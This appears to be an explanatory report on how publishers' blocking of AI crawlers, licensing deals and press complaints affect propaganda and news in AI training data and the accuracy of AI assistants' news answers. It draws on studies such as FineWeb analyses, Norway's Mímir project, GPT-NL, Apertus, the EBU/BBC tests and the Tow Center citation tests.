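Some evidence points the other way. Jaidka and Furniturewala, whom Yang also cites, ran more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections through an AI search tool and Google News, and the AI tool returned more low-quality material. However, they had built the tool themselves from GPT-4o and a news database, so it may have performed differently from commercial products. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the Arabic site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was among GPT-4o mini's main sources for Arabic questions, after Al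 Jazeera. That is worrying, though RT can report an uncontroversial fact correctly.

Studies that rate whole websites, such as Yang's, will miss some propaganda. Researchers from the Weizenbaum Institute, Oxford and Bern compiled *SWARM* (2026), a set of 2,183 search results in nine languages, and had trained coders check whether each page supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported one, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Yang's study also lacked quality ratings for the outlets that received about a fifth of its news citations.

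Propaganda seems uncommon in answers to ordinary questions but common in answers about subjects that propagandists have targeted and reliable outlets have neglected. None of these studies shows that publishers' blocking has made it more common. To find out, researchers would have to ask an assistant the same questions with and without access to the blocked sites, and count how often it cited unreliable ones.

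AI companies could reduce the risk without new licences by checking individual pages as well as websites, but this is difficult to automate. On SWARM's pages, the best language model scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms, and smaller models often misclassified pages about a propaganda claim as supporting it.

Companies may also feel little pressure from users to choose better sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news, and found no significant link between outlet quality and which answer people preferred. An assistant could warn readers when it finds only doubtful sources. In a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan sites posing as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited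 Partisan News Sites* (2026).

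## How do opt-outs and licences change the news in training data?

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. If AI companies respect those refusals, more of the news they can freely copy for training comes from unreliable sites. Developers have several ways to correct this, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether they use them. Losing reputable news may also matter less than publishers hope. In experiments, removing news from a model's training data hardly affected its general ability, although newspapers did improve a model's command of a small language.

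### What outsiders can find out

Because a finished model holds no list of the newspapers it learned from, outsiders depend on what its developer discloses.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they scraped the most text, normally the top 10%. They also state whether they bought licences from rights holders, but don't have to name those rights holders.

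A public broadcaster might find its website listed in a developer's summary of its training data and still not know how many of its articles the developer kept after filtering, or how much weight they had in training. If the developer took the articles from Common Crawl, a public web archive, the summary may name only the archive.

Researchers therefore mostly study open datasets such as FineWeb, a cleaned selection of English text from Common Crawl. They can trace its text to particular websites and count how much comes from each kind of news outlet. Large AI companies often start from similar material, but they filter it and add other sources in private, so changes in FineWeb are only a rough guide to what goes into their models.

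### Which news sites refuse AI crawlers

Two studies that first appeared in October 2025 examined which news sites keep AI crawlers out. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. The classification came from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers rate news sites for factual accuracy and political bias. The researchers downloaded each site's robots.txt file from servers in seven parts of the world, in case the site responded differently depending on the visitor's location.

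Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely refused at least one AI crawler. Across all working sites, counting those without the file as refusing no crawlers, the rates were about 58% and 7%. Misinformation sites are more likely to lack the file. The gap has widened because refusals spread quickly among reputable sites, while the rate at misinformation sites rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025.

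Misinformation sites may have fewer staff to maintain the files that restrict AI crawlers, but size doesn't seem to explain everything. Of the 14 misinformation sites the researchers could reach among the world's 10,000 most visited, 10 placed no restrictions on AI crawlers.

However, the gap disappears for at least one kind of blocking, in which a site's server refuses a bot's request. When the researchers requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, servers refused at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. Many of these sites probably use security software that blocks unfamiliar bots, whatever their owners think about AI. Comparing only robots.txt files may therefore overstate how much easier it is to copy misinformation sites than reputable ones.

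Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but they looked at political leaning as well as accuracy:

| Rating of the outlet | Share that refuse OpenAI's GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Any mistakes in the ratings would affect both studies, because both depend on them. The ratings also mostly cover English-language sites, so these results may not hold for news in other languages, such as Polish or Arabic.

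The pattern makes economic sense because a newspaper that sells subscriptions loses something when an AI company copies its articles, while the owners of a site that exists to spread a political message may welcome the extra reach.

### How refusals change the mixture

Suppose 900 reliable news sites and 100 unreliable ones are available for training, each with the same amount of text. If 60% of the reliable sites and 10% of the unreliable ones withdraw, 360 reliable and 90 unreliable sites remain. The unreliable sites' share of the text rises from 10% to 20% (90 of 450 sites).

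The ratio of unreliable to reliable sites has grown by a factor of

(1 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 2.25

This factor depends only on the two refusal rates, so the damage varies with how much unreliable text there was to begin with. If only 1% of the sites had been unreliable, the same withdrawals would have raised their share to 2.2%.

A developer can offset some or all of the change:

| What the developer does after the withdrawals | Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable share |
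|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| Licenses 100 of the reliable sites that withdrew | 460 | 90 | 16.4% |
| Uses each reliable site's text 2.25 times as often | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| Filters out 80% of the unreliable text and, by mistake, 10% of the reliable text | 324 | 18 | 5.3% |

In this example, even a fairly crude filter reduces the unreliable share of news more than 100 licences do. But the example counts every site equally, which could understate the effect of licences, because AI companies tend to license the largest publishers, whose archives may contain as much text as dozens of small sites. It could also understate the unreliable share, because a propaganda network can publish millions of articles a year.

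Copies of older articles reduce the effect further. If the developer trains on ten years of articles and the refusals affect only the last two, the unreliable share of the whole collection rises to just 11%. This assumes that each year would have supplied the same amount without the refusals. The share would approach 20% over the following years as the developer replaced old articles with new ones.

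### What changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this kind of shift in FineWeb. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The relative fall is large, but the share was tiny in both years.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined about 15,200 websites using an older measure of each site's political audience, which other researchers built from the tweets of accounts linked to US voter records. A site scores −1 if only registered Democrats shared it and +1 if only registered Republicans did. The pair call a site "hyperpartisan" if it scores −0.5 or lower, or +0.5 or higher. About 7% of the hyperpartisan sites refused GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of the sites in between. The hyperpartisan share of FineWeb's text, presumably counting only sites with a score, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025.

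Refusals could account for most of that rise. If refusals had removed 18.5% of the balanced text and 7% of the hyperpartisan text, the hyperpartisan share would have risen from 27.7% to 30.4%. This calculation assumes that refusing sites are of average size and ignores changes in which pages Common Crawl visits, so the close match may be partly luck. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the change.

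The size of the change is also uncertain. The rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is a relative increase of about 12%, but the paper's discussion section compares the periods before and after 2023 and gives increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones. The different periods might account for some of this discrepancy, but the paper doesn't explain it.

"Hyperpartisan" is a rather misleading label for these sites. In text from the left-wing group, "NIH" (the US medical research agency) appeared unusually often with "grants", and "Yale" with "student". In text from the right-wing group, "Jesus" appeared unusually often with "God". Many of the sites may therefore be universities and churches with politically one-sided audiences, so training on more of their text wouldn't necessarily mean training on more propaganda.

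There was also no sign of a general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb's text that an automated grader rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But the grader didn't check whether the text was true, so the rise is little evidence that the news is accurate.

### Training a model without the news

Changes in the mixture may not matter much if news contributes little to a model. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training small models that differed only in their data. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. For another, they removed every site that refused any of the main AI training crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. The BBC and Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, were among the sites that lost the most pages.

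To simulate a complete withdrawal by the press, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from a third model's training data, which cut roughly another 4% of the text. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests | Questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 28.9% |
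| Without the sites that refuse crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The three models did equally well on general tests of subjects such as school science and common sense. Removing the news publishers also didn't lower scores on separate questions about political claims and about facts that change over time.

The last column comes from 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the researchers generated from Times articles. Fan and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a loss of specific knowledge, but a drop of 1.4 points could easily be chance, because each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%, and these models were too small to know much about the articles in the first place. GPT-4o got 89.8% of the same questions right without being shown the articles, perhaps because OpenAI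 had trained it on them or because other outlets had reported the same facts.

Removing the Times's website also left some of its text in the data. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a page from nytimes.com. After the researchers removed the sites that refused crawlers, 0.267% still did, so about three-quarters of the matches remained, often because a blog or another site had republished an article. To respect the newspaper's refusal fully, a developer would have to exclude its website and also search the rest of the data for its text.

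News may be more useful for recognising falsehoods. The models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on claims that people had deliberately altered to mislead an AI, and Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help a model resist such claims. They didn't test this separately, and the missing sites also included medical and scientific publishers.

Medical publishers seem harder to replace than newspapers. The researchers took a model trained only on permitted text and added the largest opted-out medical sites near the end of training. Its scores on medical questions rose by about 2 points. Adding the largest opted-out news sites instead did not improve its score on questions drawn from Reuters articles. The comparison slightly favours the medical sites, which supplied about 10 billion tokens, while the news sites supplied about 1 billion.

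These results come from models far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so they might lose more when a newspaper withdraws its articles. FineWeb-Edu also favours textbook-like pages, and a dataset with more news might have shown a bigger effect.

### Norway tests the value of its newspapers

There is so much text in English that other websites can replace most of what one group of publishers withholds, but there is much less in Norwegian. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if AI developers used their work. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what that work contributes to a model.

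The resulting project, Mímir, had the publishers' consent. The library already held digital copies of about 85% of the newspapers ever published in Norway. The public broadcaster NRK, its commercial rival TV 2 and two newspaper groups supplied text where a scan was poor or an article was behind a paywall.

In their report on the project, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 40 billion words, without the publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They trained another on about 82 billion words that included them, and it scored 6.7% higher in total across nine skills. To find out which material helped, they continued training the first model on different parts of the publishers' collection:

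| Added text | Words | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | +5.2% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |

Newspapers helped the model more than any kind of book did, but mainly by teaching it Norwegian. Its score on tests of grammar, punctuation and idiom rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and its translation score rose from 41.6 to 52.9. Its score for world knowledge barely changed, from 41.1 to 41.6. It got worse at summarising, reading comprehension, and tests of fairness and truthfulness. Across the seven skills other than language and translation, it lost a combined total of nearly 5 points.

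The original model didn't get the extra training that the variants received, so some of the newspaper variant's 6.4% gain may be due to longer training. The extra training can't explain all of the gain, because the fiction variant got the same number of additional steps and did worse than the original.

How much the newspapers helped also depended heavily on the model used at the start. The team repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing French model trained mainly on English, instead of training from nothing. The total score was 483.0 with the publishers' material and 480.3 without it. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model with enough other training gains little from more text, or that Mistral's developer had already used similar material. They couldn't find out which, because the company hasn't fully disclosed its data.

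A large AI company's situation is closer to the second case, because it trains one model on many languages and much more text. Norwegian publishers therefore probably have the most to offer developers that build a Norwegian model from scratch, which are also the least able to pay.

The library had planned to release the models that didn't use the restricted collection, but after seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements it was relying on. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the data and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. This showed that publishers could withdraw their text and that a developer could manage without that part of it.

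### Models built on permission

Some European developers have tried to build models that publishers wouldn't object to. GPT-NL, a Dutch model, is trained only on text that its developers have explicit permission to use, such as public-sector documents, openly licensed works and licensed archives. The developers leave out the general web, although EU law would let them analyse pages whose owners hadn't opted out.

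The research organisation TNO leads the GPT-NL project. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), members of the trade body NDP Nieuwsmedia agreed to supply archives from more than 30 news titles, and the news agency ANP also joined. TNO expected their articles to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text in the training data. The agreement with NDP covers commercial publishers, so archives from Dutch public broadcasters would need separate permission.

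A publisher can't take its articles back out of a trained model, which is one of the hardest problems in selling training rights. According to TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the developers first wanted to let contributors leave at any time but found it unrealistic to retrain the model for each one. Under the final licence, if a publisher leaves, either the developers take steps to keep its text out of the model's answers, or the publisher keeps receiving payment until a new version replaces the model. A publisher negotiating with a commercial AI company could ask for the same terms.

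Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025 by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, was trained on the open web, excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers. *Apertus* (2025), its technical report, describes applying current refusals to pages that web archives copied years earlier. A newspaper that opts out today can therefore keep its old articles out of a future version, which isn't possible if a developer keeps using old copies. More sites refused GPTBot than any other AI crawler. The filter removed more text in English than in other languages.

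The two models' results suggest that respecting opt-outs lowers a model's performance much less than relying on licences alone. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares them on four Dutch-language tests. The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, did better on all four than GPT-NL, which has 26 billion according to slides from GPT-NL (2026). On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing, while Apertus scored about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched.

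Open Future acknowledges that this isn't a controlled experiment. Apertus had more training text, and GPT-NL's developers still planned to fine-tune their model after these tests. Open Future also campaigns for a levy on AI companies instead of individual training licences, so the result suits its argument. TNO says GPT-NL summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", but its progress report includes no scores. Open Future, by contrast, says GPT-NL's summarising score is equivalent to that of a small model that can't summarise Dutch well.

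GPT-NL is probably worse because of the web text left out of its training data, since newspapers can't replace the web's range of subjects and styles. The news archives themselves are unlikely to have made it worse. Open Future cites a former project leader for one of the partners, who estimates that GPT-NL had less than 55 billion tokens of Dutch text. One public collection of web pages contains more than 150 billion.

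A weak model would also bring publishers little money. The contributors to GPT-NL share half of the net licence revenue, and the news publishers got nothing in advance. If the model earned €1 million a year from licences after costs, the contributors would share €500,000. The deal set a precedent for asking permission, but so far it is poor evidence that publishers make money by giving it.

GPT-NL's developers disclose more about their training data than commercial developers usually do. They have published the openly licensed part, which *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes. For the copyrighted part, including the news archives, TNO planned to publish only metadata, so outsiders could learn roughly what it contains without reading the articles.

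### Background knowledge and today's news

A model can't provide today's news from its training data alone, even if that data includes every newspaper archive. GPT-NL's main training ran from June to December 2025, and TNO planned a wider release in the second half of 2026, so the model would be at least six months out of date when most customers first used it.

An assistant needs retrieval to answer questions about current events, and the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested did much worse without it. If a broadcaster refuses only training crawlers, this should therefore have little effect on answers about yesterday's vote. Refusing the crawlers that build search indexes affects those answers much more directly.

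Training could still affect how an assistant uses the pages it finds. A model trained on years of reliable reporting about a politician might more readily detect that a newly retrieved quotation is out of character, or that a website is imitating a real newspaper. The weaker scores on altered claims in Fan and colleagues' experiment give this idea some support. To test it properly, researchers could give the same retrieved pages, some of them false, to models trained with and without reputable news, and compare how often each model repeated the falsehoods.

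## Has pressure from the press made AI systems more accurate?

Pressure from news organisations has made Apple and Google withdraw particular AI features and answers, sometimes within days. There is much less evidence that it has made AI systems' answers more accurate in general. Models and search tools were improving anyway, so a drop in errors after a complaint doesn't prove that the complaint caused it.

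Suppose an assistant keeps naming the old finance minister and credits a public broadcaster for the mistake. The broadcaster could:

- publicise the error, so that the company fixes it to avoid embarrassment
- send the company the question and answer, so that its engineers can find the cause
- open its website to the company's crawlers, so that the assistant can find the report of the resignation
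- sign a licence that obliges the company to check attributions and correct mistakes
- sue over the false attribution, so that mistakes become expensive
- ask a regulator to require greater accuracy

The company might respond by improving its system or by suppressing that one answer. Either would protect the broadcaster's reputation on this question, but only improving the system would also help with questions about the next minister to resign.

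### Apple's false alerts

Apple's notification summaries use AI to condense alerts from an iPhone app into a line or two. In December 2024 some users saw a summary under the BBC's logo with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained that month, and Apple didn't respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

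The feature made other mistakes. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that, before the world darts final had taken place, one alert under the BBC's logo said Luke Littler had won it. Another said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The software developer Willison (2024) records that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". When Apple eventually replied to the BBC, it promised a software update to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics said this didn't go far enough, and in mid-January 2025 Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps.

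This is the clearest example of public embarrassment working. Within weeks Apple went from planning a label to suspending the feature, with no new model or court ruling in between that might explain the change. But the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders and a Washington Post columnist were also criticising Apple, so nobody can say how much the BBC achieved by itself.

The conditions also favoured the critics. The errors appeared on people's lock screens, beside a trusted logo, in a few words that anyone could check and photograph. The feature was optional and ran only on the latest iPhones, so Apple lost little by suspending it. By contrast, an AI assistant's mistakes are scattered across millions of private conversations, and a company can't stop its assistant answering questions about the news without making it much less useful.

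Suspending the feature for news apps stopped the false news alerts but didn't make the model better at summarising. Apple kept summarising alerts from other apps, with the summaries shown in italics. Silicon Republic reported that the news summaries would return with a message that the feature was still in testing and could make mistakes, and that users could turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen.

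Apple brought the summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025. It let users choose whether to have them for news apps and warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Reporters Without Borders had wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, which no current model could guarantee. Apple may have improved the model during the break, but outsiders can't tell because it doesn't appear to have published error rates from before and after.

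By November 2026 the BBC was one of the licensed partners for Apple's Siri AI. Neither side has said whether the earlier dispute helped the BBC win any checks on how Siri AI presents BBC reports.

### Google's answers about liver tests

In early January 2026, the Guardian reported that several of Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health information. For example, a search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned a summary with figures that didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. According to The Independent, experts warned that severely ill people might believe their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments.

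By 11 January, Google had removed the AI Overviews for two searches, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and the other for the normal range for liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed two days later that neither search produced one. But when the Guardian tried variations such as "lft reference range", where "lft" is short for liver function test, Google initially still showed a summary, according to TechBriefly (2026). Android Authority points out that Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for all health searches.

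Suppose half of all AI answers about liver tests are misleading, and the two exact phrases make up 10% of the searches. Removing the summaries for those phrases lowers the share of searches with a misleading answer from 50% to 45%. If every answer instead included a reminder to compare results with the range on the user's own laboratory report, this would also help people making the other 90% of searches.

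Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* reports that Google told the Guardian it doesn't comment on individual removals, and that it works to "make broad improvements" when AI Overviews lack context. Google may well have made some improvements, but it gave no dates or measurements by which to check.

Google has previously made broader fixes after public ridicule. In May 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched in the US, some included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Google said it then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and posts by ordinary users. These changes addressed a cause of the errors, because the glue advice came from an old Reddit joke and the advice about rocks came from a satirical article.

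In the liver case, the Guardian was investigating Google rather than defending its own articles. The summaries hadn't misquoted the newspaper, so neither its licence terms nor a trademark claim would have helped. For errors like these, publicity may be the only pressure a newspaper can apply.

### How AI companies answered the broadcasters

The EBU and BBC study of October 2025 covered far more errors than either of these cases, but no company is known to have changed a product because of it. Reuters asked the four companies for comment, but its story, which the Deccan Herald carried, contained only general statements they had made earlier. Google had said on its website that it welcomed feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to stop models from making things up. Perplexity had said on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had a factual accuracy of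 93.9%.

Perplexity's figure is compatible with the broadcasters' results, because the broadcasters tested its ordinary free version, not Deep Research, and judged whole answers. If an answer contains six claims and each has a 93.9% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.939⁶, or about 69%. Nearly a third of such answers would contain a mistake, though not necessarily a serious one.

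OpenAI has answered several critical studies in nearly the same words. When researchers at Columbia University sent it their findings in March 2025, it replied that it helped 400 million weekly users discover quality content and had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. It had given the same researchers an almost identical statement about an earlier study. DW (2025) reports that OpenAI also gave a similar general statement to the BBC in February 2025, after the broadcaster's first test. A press office's standard reply is weak evidence of what the engineers are doing, but it suggests that these studies embarrassed OpenAI less than the false alerts embarrassed Apple.

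Error reports could still have improved accuracy through private work with AI companies. The EBU and BBC released a toolkit of common failures for developers, which is meant to be an "evolving resource". The EBU said at the time that its members already worked closely with many AI developers and that it was talking to large technology companies on its members' behalf. However, no AI company appears to have said that it uses the toolkit, and the two sides don't appear to have published any joint standard or test results by December 2026.

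The broadcasters' later statements also suggest that the talks had achieved little. In July 2026, the EBU was still calling for enforceable accountability for accuracy. According to Advanced Television, Luis Jiménez of the EBU's Eurovision News complained that AI companies were putting themselves between newsrooms and audiences and hiding the bylines and editorial principles that make journalists accountable.

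### Licensed and blocked publishers in the Tow Center test

Access and licences ought to help an assistant find the right article and credit the right outlet. Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the results. The researchers chose 20 publishers, including some that blocked AI crawlers, some that had contracts with AI companies and some that were suing them. They gave every tool one excerpt from each of ten articles per publisher and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

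The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, although an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but signalled doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer.

A contract didn't reliably improve the results:

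| Publisher | Position at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deals with OpenAI and Perplexity | Among the most accurately identified publishers, but not always correct |
| San Francisco Chronicle | Covered by its owner's deal with OpenAI | ChatGPT identified one excerpt in ten and gave no link |
| Texas Tribune | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three excerpts in ten |
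| National Geographic | Blocked Perplexity and had no deal with it | Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts |
| USA Today | Blocked ChatGPT's crawler | ChatGPT cited a copy of an article on Yahoo News |

Ten excerpts are too few to judge how well ChatGPT identifies a single publisher's articles. If it identifies one of the ten, its true success rate for that newspaper could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The researchers also ran each query only once. Still, the San Francisco Chronicle's result would not have occurred under a licence that guaranteed correct attribution.

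Access alone didn't help much either. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's AI to use their content, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Copilot relies on the same crawler as the Bing search engine, so no publisher blocked it, but it declined more queries than any other tool. Perplexity Pro, by contrast, identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it.

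Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that its deals were intended to ensure accurate presentation, but that the AI companies hadn't committed to being 100% accurate. Such a commitment would be unrealistic. An obligation to correct reported errors by a deadline would be easier to meet, but Howard didn't mention one.

The Tow Center's results are now old, and they concern whether a tool can find an article, not whether it quotes the article correctly. Nobody appears to have published a newer test of whether AI tools quote licensed outlets more accurately. The closest evidence comes from the EBU study, in which assistants still misquoted broadcasters that had lifted their blocks for the study.

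### Errors that access can't fix

Some mistakes happen because an assistant doesn't search the web. Searches cost money and slow down the answer, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need one. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes an exchange from January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened.

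Wired attributed the mistake to the age of the model's training data. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributed the mistake to inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches the web. Perplexity also denied the capture when Wired asked, and a company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

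If this explanation is right, opening more newspapers to ChatGPT's crawlers wouldn't have prevented its error. Wired's article may have prompted OpenAI to fix the system. But the system may also have run a search the second time without any fix, and two answers are too few to tell which happened.

### Lawsuits and regulation

Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent some errors, especially false attributions, which American publishers are already suing over. No court has yet found an AI company liable for attributing invented text to a newspaper, so it is too early to measure any effect on accuracy. A lawsuit can also make answers worse if the company responds by avoiding the publisher's articles.

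Radio-Canada, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, found that 58% of the 108 sources in the ChatGPT answers it graded for the EBU study were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests that the lawsuit may be the reason but acknowledges that its effect is unknown. Comparing these answers with the French-language ones graded by Radio France and the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which are not part of the lawsuit, would show whether ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia as heavily in those answers.

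Regulators have done more about publishers' control over their content than about errors. Britain's rules for Google cover opting out and fair ranking but don't set a maximum error rate for news. The EBU and its members want EU and national authorities to enforce existing laws, such as those on digital services and media pluralism.

Independent audits could do more for accuracy, because an auditor with access to a company's systems could see what it fixed and when. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that most people now agreed AI companies should submit to such audits. He was talking mainly about safety, though, and agreeing in principle doesn't commit a company to anything until someone names the auditor.

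### Telling pressure from ordinary progress

A published error can disappear even if nobody fixes it. Suppose an assistant gets each of 100 questions wrong one time in five, at random. A journalist asks every question once and publishes the 20 wrong answers. Readers who try those 20 questions the next day will get about 16 right answers, so the company will appear to have fixed most of the errors. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to ask each question many times before and after publication.

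They also need to know how much the assistant improved on comparable questions that nobody had publicised:

effect of pressure = (P₁ − P₂) − (U₁ − U₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the error rates on the publicised questions before and after the article, and U₁ and U₂ are the rates on the unpublicised ones. Adding reworded versions of the publicised questions would reveal a narrow repair. The results might look like this:

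| Questions | Errors before | Errors after | Fall, in points | Fall beyond the unpublicised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised, exact wording | 40% | 10% | 30 | 15 |
| Publicised, reworded | 40% | 22% | 18 | 3 |
| Similar but unpublicised | 40% | 25% | 15 | – |

In this example, ordinary progress accounts for half of the improvement on the exact questions. Pressure accounts for the other 15 points but has had little effect on the reworded questions. If each error rate were based on 500 independent answers, the margin of error on the last column would be about 8 points, so only the 15-point effect would be convincing, not the 3-point effect on the reworded questions.

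The method can understate the effect of press pressure. If publicity leads a company to improve its whole system, answers to the unpublicised questions improve too, and the formula counts that improvement as ordinary progress. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing companies. The broadcasters graded ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity but not Claude, Grok or Meta AI. If the four graded assistants had since improved faster at news questions than the other three, that would be some evidence that publicity improved whole systems.

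The date an error disappears can also help show whether the company fixed it specifically. It probably did if the error disappears two days after a newspaper reports it, with no new model in between, but probably didn't if the error disappears the day a new model is released. Full Fact is well placed to detect these differences because it asks leading models the same questions every day. But it has published its 22 questions and the answers it considers correct, so a company could fix those answers and little else. To prevent this, Full Fact would need to keep some questions secret in future rounds.

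Researchers could test whether licences improve accuracy by comparing a newspaper that signs a deal with a similar one that doesn't. Software could check an assistant's quotations from both newspapers against the original articles. If only the licensed newspaper's quotations became more accurate, the licence would be a likely cause. The comparison should begin before the deal, because AI companies tend to license large outlets whose articles may already be easier to find and quote.

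### What the BBC's two tests suggest

The only test that a broadcaster has repeated showed an improvement, but there are several possible explanations for it. The BBC gave the assistants access to its site for the first test and published the results in February 2025 (Owen, 2025). Significant issues were less common in the new answers it collected that May and June. In those three months, companies could have acted on complaints or released better models.

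The companies' assistants improved in different ways. According to the EBU, Gemini's factual accuracy improved greatly, and the share of its answers with a serious lack of context fell from 36% to 5%. A newer model could easily explain these gains. ChatGPT was still using GPT-4o and became no more accurate, but it had fewer sourcing problems. That fits OpenAI's statement that it had worked on citations, though OpenAI credited its partners rather than its critics and had already made the statement before the BBC's second test.

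Gemini's links are the best hint of a narrow repair. In the first test, 25 of the 362 answers to the BBC had no link to a specific page, and most of those came from Gemini. In the second, only one of 237 lacked such a link. Yet about half of Gemini's answers to the BBC had a significant sourcing problem, roughly as many as before. Google seems to have fixed the missing links without ensuring that the linked pages supported the answers.

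Across all the broadcasters in the second test, 42% of Gemini's answers still had no direct link. Google may have concentrated on the BBC, which had complained publicly, or Gemini may handle links better in English, as the EBU found assistants generally do. Separate results for CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR, which also asked their questions in English, would help show which explanation is right.

### Why companies fix some errors and leave others

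The argument for pressure has support beyond the two withdrawals. AI companies rarely publish error rates for news, so without outside tests, users would hardly know how often assistants misquote or which assistant does it most. Google's changes after the glue and rocks episode also suggest that publicity can lead a company to fix the cause of a problem. Even a narrow fix can matter a great deal when the error is dangerous, because someone with liver disease is better off with no AI summary than with one that says a bad result is normal.

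Apple suspended a feature and Google deleted summaries for two phrases, but neither company showed that its system had become more accurate. The largest documented improvements have more ordinary explanations than press pressure, such as newer models and better search. Companies would have wanted those even without complaints from journalists, because they also help people who use assistants for homework or shopping.

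Commercial incentives don't always favour accuracy. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most would miss a source that doesn't support the answer. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU cites, have argued that the usual training and testing methods reward models for guessing instead of expressing uncertainty. A company that made its assistant say "I don't know" more often might please broadcasters but score lower on the benchmarks it advertises.

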